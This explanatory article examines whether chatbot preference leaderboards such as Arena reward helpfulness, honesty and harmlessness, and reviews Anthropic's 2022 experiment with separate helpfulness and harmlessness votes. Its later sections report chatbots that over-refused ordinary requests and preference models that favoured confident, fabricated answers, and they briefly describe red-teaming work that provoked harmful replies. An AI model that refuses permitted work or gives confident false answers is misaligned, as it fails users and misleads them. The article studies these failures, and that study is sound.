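# Whether chatbot preference rankings measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, or reward only one of them

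## The three properties and how votes become a ranking

Chatbots are language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, with further training in how to answer people's requests. Developers often say the aim of that further training is to make a chatbot helpful, honest and harmless. The best-known public ranking of chatbots comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors see two answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns millions of these votes into one number for each model. Leading developers cite the ranking, and buyers use rankings of this kind to choose a model. A high number might mean that a model has all three properties or that it is unusually strong in one, and the number alone doesn't show which.

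### Helpful, honest and harmless

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as a working standard for AI assistants in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). By the time *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* was published in 2024, the standard had become one of the most prominent in the field, though its definitions were still loose.

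Helpfulness means doing what the user asks, well and efficiently. A helpful model also asks a follow-up question when the request leaves something out, and redirects a user whose request is based on a mistake. Honesty means giving information that is true as far as the model can tell, with the right degree of confidence, and not misleading the user about the world or about the model itself. Answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be right about 80 percent of the time, and it should not fake feelings or hide what it is from someone who asks. Harmlessness means not causing or assisting harm to the user or to others, so the model should avoid giving offensive answers as well as helping with dangerous acts.

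Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the three properties can conflict, and it is easy to find examples for each pair. Helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness when a user asks how to build a bomb, because the answer that best completes the task is also the most dangerous. Honesty can conflict with harmlessness when the truth is painful, as when a man whose father has died of cancer asks whether an earlier scan would have saved him, and the true answer is probably yes. Helpfulness conflicts with honesty when someone asks what a share will cost in a year and wants a single figure with no hedging, because a model can give one only by expressing confidence it does not have.

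Someone who compares two answers to any of these requests has to choose one, and the vote records the choice but not the reason for it.

### One battle on Arena

Researchers from LMSYS, a group with members at several Californian universities, began collecting votes in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the first table about a week later, ranking nine models on 4,700 votes. The project became a company in 2025 and took the name Arena on 28 January 2026. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and revenue running at $100 million a year. According to its *FAQ*, Arena makes money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so its customers include companies whose models it ranks.

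A battle starts when a visitor types a prompt, which can be anything, such as a question about a rash on a child's arm. The platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled A and B instead of by name. Four buttons let the visitor choose A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The visitor may continue the conversation with both models before voting. The platform reveals the names after the vote, and it does not count votes cast after seeing the names.

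Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, left the prompt open to get fresh and varied requests. They asked people to compare two answers because it is hard to hold many different people to one grading rubric. Picking the better of two answers is also easier than giving one answer a mark out of ten. But this design leaves no rubric that could include truth or safety.

Vote collection has since become more complicated. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that drop repeated prompts (about 10 percent of all votes), conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name (under 4 percent), and voters whose patterns look arbitrary. Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which it converts into battles partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the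 one the user had been talking to. Neither effect has anything to do with helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, but both were strong enough to need correction, so Arena now estimates and removes them.

### What voters are told

Arena gives voters very little guidance on how to judge responses. Its help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (November 2026) has one instruction on this: "Vote on which response you prefer." In *How It Works*, Arena says slightly more, asking visitors to "decide which answer best fits your needs". Neither page mentions accuracy or harm to the user or anyone else.

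Arena's question leaves out honesty, but other people who collect such comparisons have included it. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers told the crowdworkers on their helpfulness task to pick the more helpful and honest answer. The instruction may have had little effect, since the researchers mostly let workers decide what those words meant.

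When people vote and who votes matter as much as the wording. In the data of January 2024, the average conversation ran to 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single exchange. Anything the parent learns about the rash from a doctor a week later comes too late to affect the vote. The person who wrote the prompt is also the judge, so if an answer helps that person hurt someone else, the victim has no vote. Such prompts are also a small part of the prompt mix (the shares of different kinds of request among the battles behind a ranking). Chiang and colleagues reported that an automatic filter flagged 3 percent of requests as unsafe, so even voters who cared a great deal about harm would have few occasions to show it.

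### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor one number for strength and predicts who wins from the difference between two such numbers. On the scale that Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50 percent. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives odds of ten to one, or 91 percent. (Statisticians usually write the formula with powers of $e$, as Chiang and colleagues do; multiplying their strengths by about 174 and adding a constant gives ratings on this scale.) In the first table of May 2023, Vicuna-13B led with 1,169 and the last of the nine models had 858. That gap of 311 points amounts to winning six times in seven.

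The 400-point scale comes from chess, where the Elo system uses the same formula but updates the ratings after each game. A player's rating changes by $K(S - E)$, where $E$ is the chance of winning that the formula gave beforehand, $S$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. Suppose two chatbots start at 1,000, $K$ is 32, and each beats the other once. The one that wins first rises to 1,016, then loses as the favourite and drops to about 998.5, while its opponent finishes at about 1,001.5. If the two votes had come in the opposite order, the final ratings would have been swapped.

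Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of a chatbot doesn't change. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore uses all the votes at once and finds the ratings under which those votes would have been most probable. The order of the votes doesn't matter, so the two chatbots in the example end up level. Ties count as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch from Elo to this method that December. The average ratings barely changed, but the margins of error became more reliable.

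The ranking method assumes that models don't change, but LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. By the formula, people would prefer the March version 57 percent of the time. LMSYS could not yet tell whether voters actually preferred it or whether the voters and their prompts had changed between the two periods. The same uncertainty applies to any rating, because a rating depends on who voted and what they asked as well as on the model.

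Fitting everything at once also lets the method compare models that have never been matched directly. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, the fit puts 191 points between each pair and predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten. This prediction assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that A is better than B in the same way that B is better than C.

A win rate against a fixed baseline avoids that assumption. Every model answers the same prompts as one chosen opponent, and its score is how often it wins. Some of the evaluations that Zheng and colleagues compared with Arena at its launch used win rates, and Anthropic's 2022 paper reported a win rate against one fixed model alongside its Elo scores. However, the results depend heavily on the opponent. If the baseline is weak, good models all win nearly always and bunch together at the top. If it has an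 odd habit, such as refusing harmless requests, a model can score well just by lacking that habit.

Bradley-Terry ratings measure only the differences between models. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, so the ratings contain no information about whether the answers are good in absolute terms. This limit matters more for honesty and harmlessness than for a contest of strength. If every model became equally less honest, the ratings could stay the same even if voters noticed.

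*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a similar pattern in general satisfaction. It studied 1.26 million blind votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. About 17 percent of the votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People had become harder to please, but the ranking stayed the same. That is reassuring about how well the ranking orders models, but it also shows that users' verdicts can change a lot without affecting that order.

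### The ranking in November 2026

On 22 November 2026 the default text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, five more models and about 50,000 more votes than four days earlier. This ranking still measures preference. It includes style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers that LMSYS (2024) introduced. In July 2026 Arena launched a version that also takes checked facts into account, but at first users had to switch it on.

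Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. The table below applies the formula to the leader's advantage over four other models. The percentages exclude ties and assume answers of similar length and formatting.

| Opponent | Rank | Rating | Gap | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 1,502 | 25 | 54% |
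| Muse Spark 1.2 | 15 | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | not in the top 15 | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

At the top of the table, rank is a poor guide to how often people will notice a difference. The best model on the list would lose to the fifteenth in 45 battles out of 100, and to a small model more than 200 points below it in more than 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the ranking in February 2026, is one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which joined in September.

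Some gaps are also smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings, so since November 2025 Arena has published a "rank spread" next to each rank, showing the best and worst positions a model could hold given all the models' margins of error. The spread can be very wide when a model has few votes. On one small version of the text ranking in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the first-place model had 179 votes, a margin of error of 47 points either way, and a spread from 1st to 38th.

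The order also depends on the mix of prompts, because the overall rating is an average over whatever people happened to ask. A third of the text votes concern software and IT, and Arena (2026) also ranks the models on those votes alone. Gemini 4 Carbon keeps first place in that ranking by one point. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by six points overall but trails it by six on software. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is not in the overall top fifteen but comes eleventh on software. These shifts are small, and some may be noise.

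### What the votes might be tracking

Voters can weigh truth and safety even though nobody tells them to. A user who catches a false claim has a good reason to vote against the answer, and one who finds an answer cruel or reckless may well do the same. The ranking could then track all three properties without a rubric. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with expert raters' votes, which gives the idea some support, though experts can miss the same things the crowd misses. If the idea is right, answers with false claims should lose battles, and a polite refusal of the bomb request should beat a set of instructions.

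The ranking could also track only helpfulness. Voters would then penalize an error only when it spoiled the task. A refusal would lose even when it was the right response, because the voter is the person who wanted the help.

In the worst case, votes would reflect only how helpful an answer looks when the user votes. Length, tidy formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user can make an answer look better than it is. The ranking would then not measure honesty or harmlessness, and it would measure helpfulness unreliably because users could choose answers that are worse by their own standards.

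What the rankings measure may well depend on the kind of request. A programmer can run both pieces of code before voting, but the parent who asked about the rash has little to judge the two answers by except how they read.

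## How a single rating can hide a trade-off

A Bradley-Terry fit uses only the names of the two models and the outcome of each vote, apart from corrections for features such as length and formatting. It leaves out what the user asked, who the user was and why they preferred one answer, so the rating is an average over all of these. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), some of whom had helped to build Arena's overall ranking, describe it this way in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*.

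The averaging is easiest to follow with a single fixed opponent. If requests come in several kinds, a model's overall win rate $W$ is

$$W = \sum_k q_k\, w_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of kind $k$ in the prompt mix and $w_k$ is the model's win rate on requests of that kind. Honesty or harmlessness can raise $W$ only through the requests that test it. How much it does so depends on how common those requests are, and on whether voters notice the difference and care about it.

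### Two models one point apart

Suppose 88 percent of requests are ordinary, 10 percent are questions whose answers voters cannot check, and 2 percent are harmful. Voters compare a careful model and a careless model, each against the same reference model, in many battles. The careful model handles ordinary requests slightly better, flags uncertain answers, and refuses harmful requests. The careless model answers every request confidently, including harmful ones. The win rates below are invented, although researchers have measured real ones for refusals.

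| Kind of request | Share of prompts | Careful model wins | Careless model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 55% | 52% |
| Uncheckable | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Harmful | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| All requests | 100% | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| Rating points above the reference | | 18 | 19 |

The careful model gains 2.6 percentage points over the careless one on ordinary requests. It loses 2.0 on the uncheckable questions and 0.8 on the harmful requests, which leaves the two models one rating point apart. It would take roughly 750,000 votes on each model to be confident that the gap was real. Anyone reading the ranking would treat the models as interchangeable, even though they respond in opposite ways to requests for help with a crime.

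If only the prompts change, to 80 percent ordinary, 10 percent uncheckable and 10 percent harmful, the careful model's win rate falls to 49.0 percent, about 7 rating points below the reference. The careless model stays about 18 points above it. This can happen without any change in the models or the users, since counting each harmful request five or six times as heavily as an ordinary one has almost the same effect as the new mix. That weight is not excessive for a request for help making a bomb.

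Voters in this example punish refusals, but harmlessness would have little effect on the rating even if voters rewarded refusals. Harmful prompts make up only 2 percent of the total, so a model that went from losing every battle on them to winning every one would gain about 14 rating points. By comparison, the gap between first and eighth place on Arena in November 2026 was 25 points.

The real mix of prompts is just as uneven, partly by accident. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30 percent concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner in 79 percent of those battles. A question about the number of r's in "strawberry" came up 205 times. Arena now filters out repeated prompts, but otherwise a vote on two replies to a greeting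 counts as much as a vote on two medical answers.

A developer who wants a higher rating has a reason to focus on the kinds of prompts that are most common in the mix. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated this with models that had several unrelated skills, where each new model had to rank first. Over 32 trials, the models specialized more and more in whichever skills the first set of prompts happened to over-represent. Real developers have other goals too, but they still have this incentive, because in the first mix above, one percentage point on ordinary requests adds as much to the rating as 44 on harmful ones.

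### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two or three models, the ratings must fit many pairs of opponents at once, and it is less obvious what they mean. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works this out for preference models, which developers fit to human comparisons in much the same way. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the data, such as the judge's identity or the criterion the judge had in mind. On Arena, hidden context also includes the prompt.

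They proved that when comparisons mix hidden contexts, the standard fit ranks the options in the order of their Borda counts. The Borda count is an old voting rule. Each person ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option that the person places below it. The version in the theorem uses shares of votes:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here $A$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, pooled across all hidden contexts. An option that nearly always wins has a count near 1. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally common. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, but LMSYS's published method reweights the votes so that each pair counts the same. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that without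 this reweighting, the platform's choice of pairs could change the ranking even with unlimited votes and unchanged voter preferences.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| Colour | Points from the two | Points from the three | Total |
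|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to red, and blue would also beat the third option in a head-to-head vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count that preference learning inherits.

The colours could instead be three answers, and the five people five votes, two cast on safety and three on usefulness. Red is then the safest answer and the second most useful, while blue is the most useful and the least safe. Red wins, which seems a reasonable compromise, but only because green is in the comparison. Without green, blue wins by three votes to two. How a rating trades safety against usefulness can therefore depend on which other models are on the list, and nobody chose those models with that trade-off in mind.

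The Borda count also ignores how much is at stake in each comparison, because a vote against a clumsy sentence and a vote against a dangerous dose look the same in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' votes. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority need the information badly. The chatbot learns from the votes to leave the grant out, though mentioning it would do more good in total. The researchers also proved that comparisons alone do not always contain enough information to rank options by their average benefit, so a cleverer method cannot fully fix this.

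To see the effect in practice, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's comparisons from 2022, in which some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained one preference model on each half of the data and a third on all of it, without labels showing which quality the workers had judged. Then they gave all three models pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

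| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model does almost as well as the first one on helpfulness, yet it prefers the harmful answer a quarter of the time. The researchers then trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where the two criteria conflict. When they scored answers by the low end of the range, one version preferred the harmful answer 13.4 percent of the time, down from 32.1 percent, and was no less accurate on helpfulness. These were small experiments on 2023 models, but they suggest that some information about the trade-off can still be recovered from the votes before the fit reduces them to one number.

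### Different voters behind the same rating

A single rating can also hide disagreement between people. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, construct two populations that judge six models, *a* to *f*. In one, 60 percent of people rank the models from *a* down to *f*, and 40 percent rank them in exactly the reverse order. The other has ten equal groups with a variety of orders. For each pair of models, the votes split the same way in both populations, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives the same ranking, with *a*, *b* and *c* on top. Everyone's favourite is among those three in the varied population, but in the divided one they are the three models that 40 percent of people like least. If those 40 percent were the people who wanted a cautious model, they could not tell from the ranking that *f* suited them.

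Real voters are less neatly divided, but rankings still depend on who votes. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, about twice the difference for ethnicity or politics. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Arena's voters are self-selected, so its average depends on which groups take part.

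### Rising standards and a moving zero

Ratings are relative, so they also do not reflect any change that all the models share. Chen and colleagues studied unchanged models and found that their order stayed stable while "both are bad" votes became increasingly common. Among the fourteen pairs of models with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, the share of these votes rose in every pair, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, so changes in who was voting cannot fully explain the increase.

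The models on the site improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that an average one from the end of that period would be expected to score 78 percent against an average one from the start. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6 percent) as at the start (19.4 percent). The data contain no text, so they can't show whether voters had become stricter about truth, safety or usefulness.

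Frick and colleagues proposed giving ratings an absolute meaning by including in the fit an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero. "Both are bad" votes pull real models towards it. Voters' rising standards are a problem for this idea because the zero would move with them. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the battles as a reference. When they estimated the drift from other models' battles and subtracted it, the average rise for 18 models shrank from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Correcting for drift would make satisfaction comparable over time, but the ratings would still measure satisfaction with the answer as a whole.

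### The case for one number

People usually have to choose one chatbot, so someone has to weigh helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness against each other. A few benchmark designers would not obviously do this better than millions of users. A voter who prefers a plainer answer because it is more candid has weighed honesty against polish, and people who have no time to test the models can use that judgment through a published rating.

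This view has some theoretical and practical support. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context acts like ordinary noise, disturbing the value of every option independently and in the same way, the fit ranks the options by their average value. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on building interactive data dashboards, with an AI judge in place of voters. Ranking by average win rate gave the same order as the Bradley-Terry fit, and giving every topic equal weight swapped only two models, whose scores overlapped. A single rating loses very little when the better model is better at nearly everything.

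The two invented models do not meet that condition. The careful model's win rate ranges from 55 percent down to 10 depending on the kind of request, while the careless model's stays between 50 and 60. The single rating is still useful to a person whose requests match the prompt mix and who values answers exactly as the voters did. For that person, the careless model is the slightly better choice. The rating is much less useful to a company building a homework helper for teenagers, because its users will ask different things and the company is responsible for what happens after they read the reply.

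The claim that voters weigh the properties sensibly also assumes that they can see differences in them. Petrova and colleagues asked participants to compare models overall and on four separate qualities after a conversation of at least three turns. Only 10 percent of the overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65 percent of the verdicts on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", a category that includes reliability and transparency as well as safe conduct. The models may have been equally good in this category, or ordinary conversations may seldom give people a reason to tell them apart. Either way, participants must have chosen most of the overall winners for other reasons.

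Choosing voters with more expertise doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which used feedback from clinical experts, the model that ranked first by preference failed on harmlessness in 18.0 percent of cases, compared with 7.2 percent for a more conservative model. The difference showed up when the experts rated harmlessness separately, but not in the preference ranking.

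### What category rankings recover

Ranking the models separately on each kind of request avoids averaging across the different kinds. In the example, readers would see that the careful model is 21 points ahead on ordinary requests, and they could weight each kind as they chose. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people do this with real Arena votes. The rankings in some categories differ a good deal from the overall ranking. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models in the data made the overall top twenty, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The researchers asked an AI model to explain those wins, and it attributed them to correctness and precision. Prompts that demand such precision are a small share of the total, so this strength hardly showed in the overall ranking.

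However, narrow categories soon run short of votes. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Requests about SQL, a language for querying databases, made up 0.6 percent of Arena's prompts, so a SQL ranking would take around a million votes in total. To address this, they trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to predict a separate set of ratings for any prompt. Rankings in established categories can also be imprecise. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026, the leader of Arena's mathematics ranking could have belonged anywhere from 1st to 29th.

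Categories may also group the votes by the wrong characteristic. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted separate rankings to groups of Arena votes and checked how well each ranking explained its own group. Rankings by language explained the votes much better than the overall ranking did, but rankings by task were only slightly better. The advantage of language is probably overstated, because some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models and each ranking was tested on the same votes it was fitted to. Small groups should have inflated the results for tasks too, so the weak result there is harder to dismiss.

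The deeper limit is that a category ranking changes only the weights $q_k$, while the win rates $w_k$ still come from votes. In the example, a ranking on uncheckable questions alone would put the careless model 141 points ahead of the careful one, and a ranking on harmful requests would put it 382 points ahead. Someone who used the second ranking to find the safest model would choose the careless one.

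Mathematics should be one of the easier cases because many questions have a definite answer. Jung and colleagues had two AI models mark the answers to such questions and kept the 2,143 battles on which both models agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one 74 percent of the time. They tended to make mistakes on complicated formulas and on precise calculations such as taxes and discount rates. When both answers were right, voters still chose a winner 56 percent of the time, apparently based on the style of the explanation. The model that ranked first by votes in mathematics ranked fourth by accuracy. The researchers could find this only by having the answers marked separately from the votes. Arena's July 2026 ranking likewise adds checked facts to the votes.

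## Anthropic's 2022 experiment with separate helpfulness and harmlessness votes

Arena asks its voters only one question, so its data can't show how the ranking would change if it asked a different one. Anthropic came close to testing this in early 2022, a year before Arena opened. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it collected separate votes on helpfulness and harmlessness from one pool of paid workers. The chatbots in the study are obsolete, but the votes are still in use. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) counted more than 28,000 downloads of the data a month.

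### Two tasks

In both tasks, a worker chatted with a model, chose between two possible replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from the chosen reply. In the helpfulness task, the worker asked for advice, information or a piece of writing, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the adversarial task, known as red teaming, the worker tried to make the model misbehave, for example by planning a bank robbery or using abusive language. The worker picked the more harmful reply, and the researchers counted the other as the more harmless one.

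The researchers asked workers to pick the more harmful reply because asking for the less harmful one had confused some of them, who were trying to provoke harm and vote against it at the same time. Picking the more harmful reply also let workers push a conversation as far toward harm as they could. But every conversation then continued from that reply, so the data had few examples of a model handling a harmful request well.

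The researchers collected votes in three rounds, using better chatbots each time.

| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness votes | Harmlessness votes |
|---|---|---|
| An early chatbot | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same chatbot, showing the best of several drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Chatbots trained on the earlier votes | 22,000 | none |

Anthropic's experiment had far fewer voters than Arena. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied some 80 percent of the data. The researchers checked how well these people wrote but did not screen them on how they voted. When the researchers later compared a sample of the votes with their own choices, the two agreed only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

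### What each set of votes taught

The researchers trained preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). To see how the two kinds of vote interact, they kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of harmlessness votes from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten. They then measured how often each model correctly predicted helpfulness and harmlessness votes left out of its training.

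Models trained on only one kind of vote did far worse than chance on the other. Random guessing would be right half the time, so these models must have learned something that was wrong for the other kind of vote. One model may have learned to reward compliance, so that it picks the reply that helps a user plan a robbery, while a model trained only on hostile conversations may tend to reward refusals everywhere.

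Tanwar and Atanasova trained small models on the same data and clearly found this second pattern. Their harmlessness-only models picked the right answer in 99 percent of test pairs where a chatbot should refuse, but in only 6 percent of pairs from the same test where it should respond. On a set of ordinary requests, they were right 18 percent of the time. The reversal is not always so strong, since the harmlessness model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained did no worse than guessing on helpfulness.

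Training on both kinds of vote mostly solved the problem for Anthropic's larger models. A small share of the second kind brought most of the gain, and after that the exact mix made little difference. The researchers also kept the data fixed and changed how heavily mistakes on harmlessness counted in training:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Here $L$ is the error that training minimizes, and $\lambda$ is the weight on harmlessness. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest model and by 1.5 percent in the largest. The researchers suggested that a large preference model may first classify a request as harmful or harmless and then apply the matching standard. Adding votes on the quality of summaries did not hurt performance, so the conflict was specific to helpfulness and harmlessness.

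### The same chatbots in different orders

The researchers used the preference models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning, in which a chatbot writes answers, a preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They trained some chatbots on helpfulness votes alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness votes. Workers then compared the finished chatbots, and the researchers calculated separate Elo ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

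Chatbots trained only on helpfulness votes were rated more helpful than those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness votes, but they were much more harmful, and workers found them far easier to provoke. Choosing a model by its helpfulness rating alone would have meant choosing the one that was easiest to misuse.

The question alone may not explain this, because the prompts also changed. Workers made ordinary requests in one test and hostile ones in the other. A third comparison suggests that the prompts matter a good deal. The researchers hired professional writers to compose model conversations, then asked workers to compare the writers' replies with the chatbots'. The chatbot trained on both kinds of vote beat the writers 56 percent of the time, and the helpfulness-only chatbot beat them 51 percent of the time. That puts the first chatbot about 35 Elo points ahead, although it had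 trailed on helpfulness in the main test. The researchers attributed this reversal to differences between the writers' prompts and the workers' usual ones.

The wording of the question also seems to matter. Later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues compared the same two types of chatbot again in *Constitutional AI*. This time they told workers that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the request and explained its objection over one that dodged it. The gap in harmlessness between the two types became much smaller. Bai and colleagues attributed this mainly to the new instruction, though they had also hired workers from a different company and retrained the chatbots.

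The clearest evidence comes from ranking the same pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, as Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers do in *Safe RLHF*. In one of their examples, a request for advice on becoming a serial killer, the answer that complies ranked higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranked higher for harmlessness. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) took a public dataset of this kind and extracted 3,552 pairs in which the more helpful answer was not the safer one.

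Arena is closer to Anthropic's helpfulness test than to the adversarial one, because it asks which answer people prefer and few of its prompts are harmful. Its single rating also contains something like the weight $\lambda$, but nobody sets Arena's weight or can work it out from the rating, whereas Anthropic's researchers could set and vary theirs.

### Honesty stayed inside the helpfulness vote

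Anthropic's researchers didn't collect separate votes on honesty, because they thought methods other than human feedback might teach it better. But they tried to make the helpfulness votes reflect honesty by telling workers that lying isn't helpful, warning them that the model would make up websites and statistics, and asking them to check facts. Workers still often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking on them.

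The preference models inherited this weakness. On a set of test comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers, the best one chose correctly 86 percent of the time, while people averaged 75 percent. But it made three mistakes with great confidence, all about honesty. In the worst, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the chatbot says it doesn't know. The other reply is a fluent account that begins with a Google search the chatbot could not have made, and says there are 270 electors, when there are 538 and 270 are needed to win. The preference model strongly favoured the second reply. The test may have been unusually hard for the preference model, because people had written these replies and it had learned only from machine-written ones.

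The larger chatbots trained on these votes improved on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the researchers thought their instruction to voters had probably helped. They also warned that voters stop penalizing errors that are subtle enough. Because voters judged honesty as part of helpfulness, the experiment could not show how the chatbots would have ranked on honesty alone.

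### Whether larger models remove the conflict

The results on model size could support using a single ranking. If a large enough model learns to help with reasonable requests and refuse harmful ones, the best models will be good at both, and a single ranking will lose little information.

Larger models predicted the votes better. Among the finished chatbots, though, workers who judged only helpfulness still preferred the version trained only for helpfulness, even at 52 billion parameters. Some earlier versions were much worse and advised users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. Replies such as "I can't answer that" did well on hostile prompts and were easy to learn, so training pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness lagged. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts. They attributed some of the remaining gap to their data, which showed models what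 to avoid and seldom what to do instead, but they expected a real conflict between the two goals to persist.

Even the large preference models did worse than chance on one kind of vote when they were trained only on the other. A bigger model or a better statistical method applied to Arena's votes would predict more accurately which answers people prefer, but it would still have only one set of votes to learn from.

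Later experiments do not settle how much model size helps. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small models. Of the test items that at least one single-purpose model got right, the mixed models also got right an average of 57 percent on helpfulness tests and 62 percent on harmlessness tests. The mixed models kept simple behaviours, such as refusing offensive requests, and lost more of the subtle ones. On tests where the more attractive answer ignores the user's instruction, harmlessness-only models were right about 64 to 74 percent of the time, while the mixed models mostly scored near 20 percent. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes models harder to fool. But the harmlessness-only models did badly on ordinary requests, so they may simply have learned to reject obliging answers. Either way, Anthropic's findings would predict these results for small models, and the results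 are weak evidence about large ones.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) fits the optimistic view less well. It studied agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, under a range of training set-ups. Safer agents tended to be less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77 percent of the variation. Training for both at once only moved an agent along that line, even though the training data included models that scored well on both, often by gathering information and then offering the user clear options before acting.

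### Separate scores in later training

Meta's researchers applied Anthropic's finding in *Llama 2* (2023). They collected more than a million comparisons under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained two preference models, one for each, which they called reward models. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators.

| | Helpfulness votes | Safety votes |
|---|---|---|
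| Helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |

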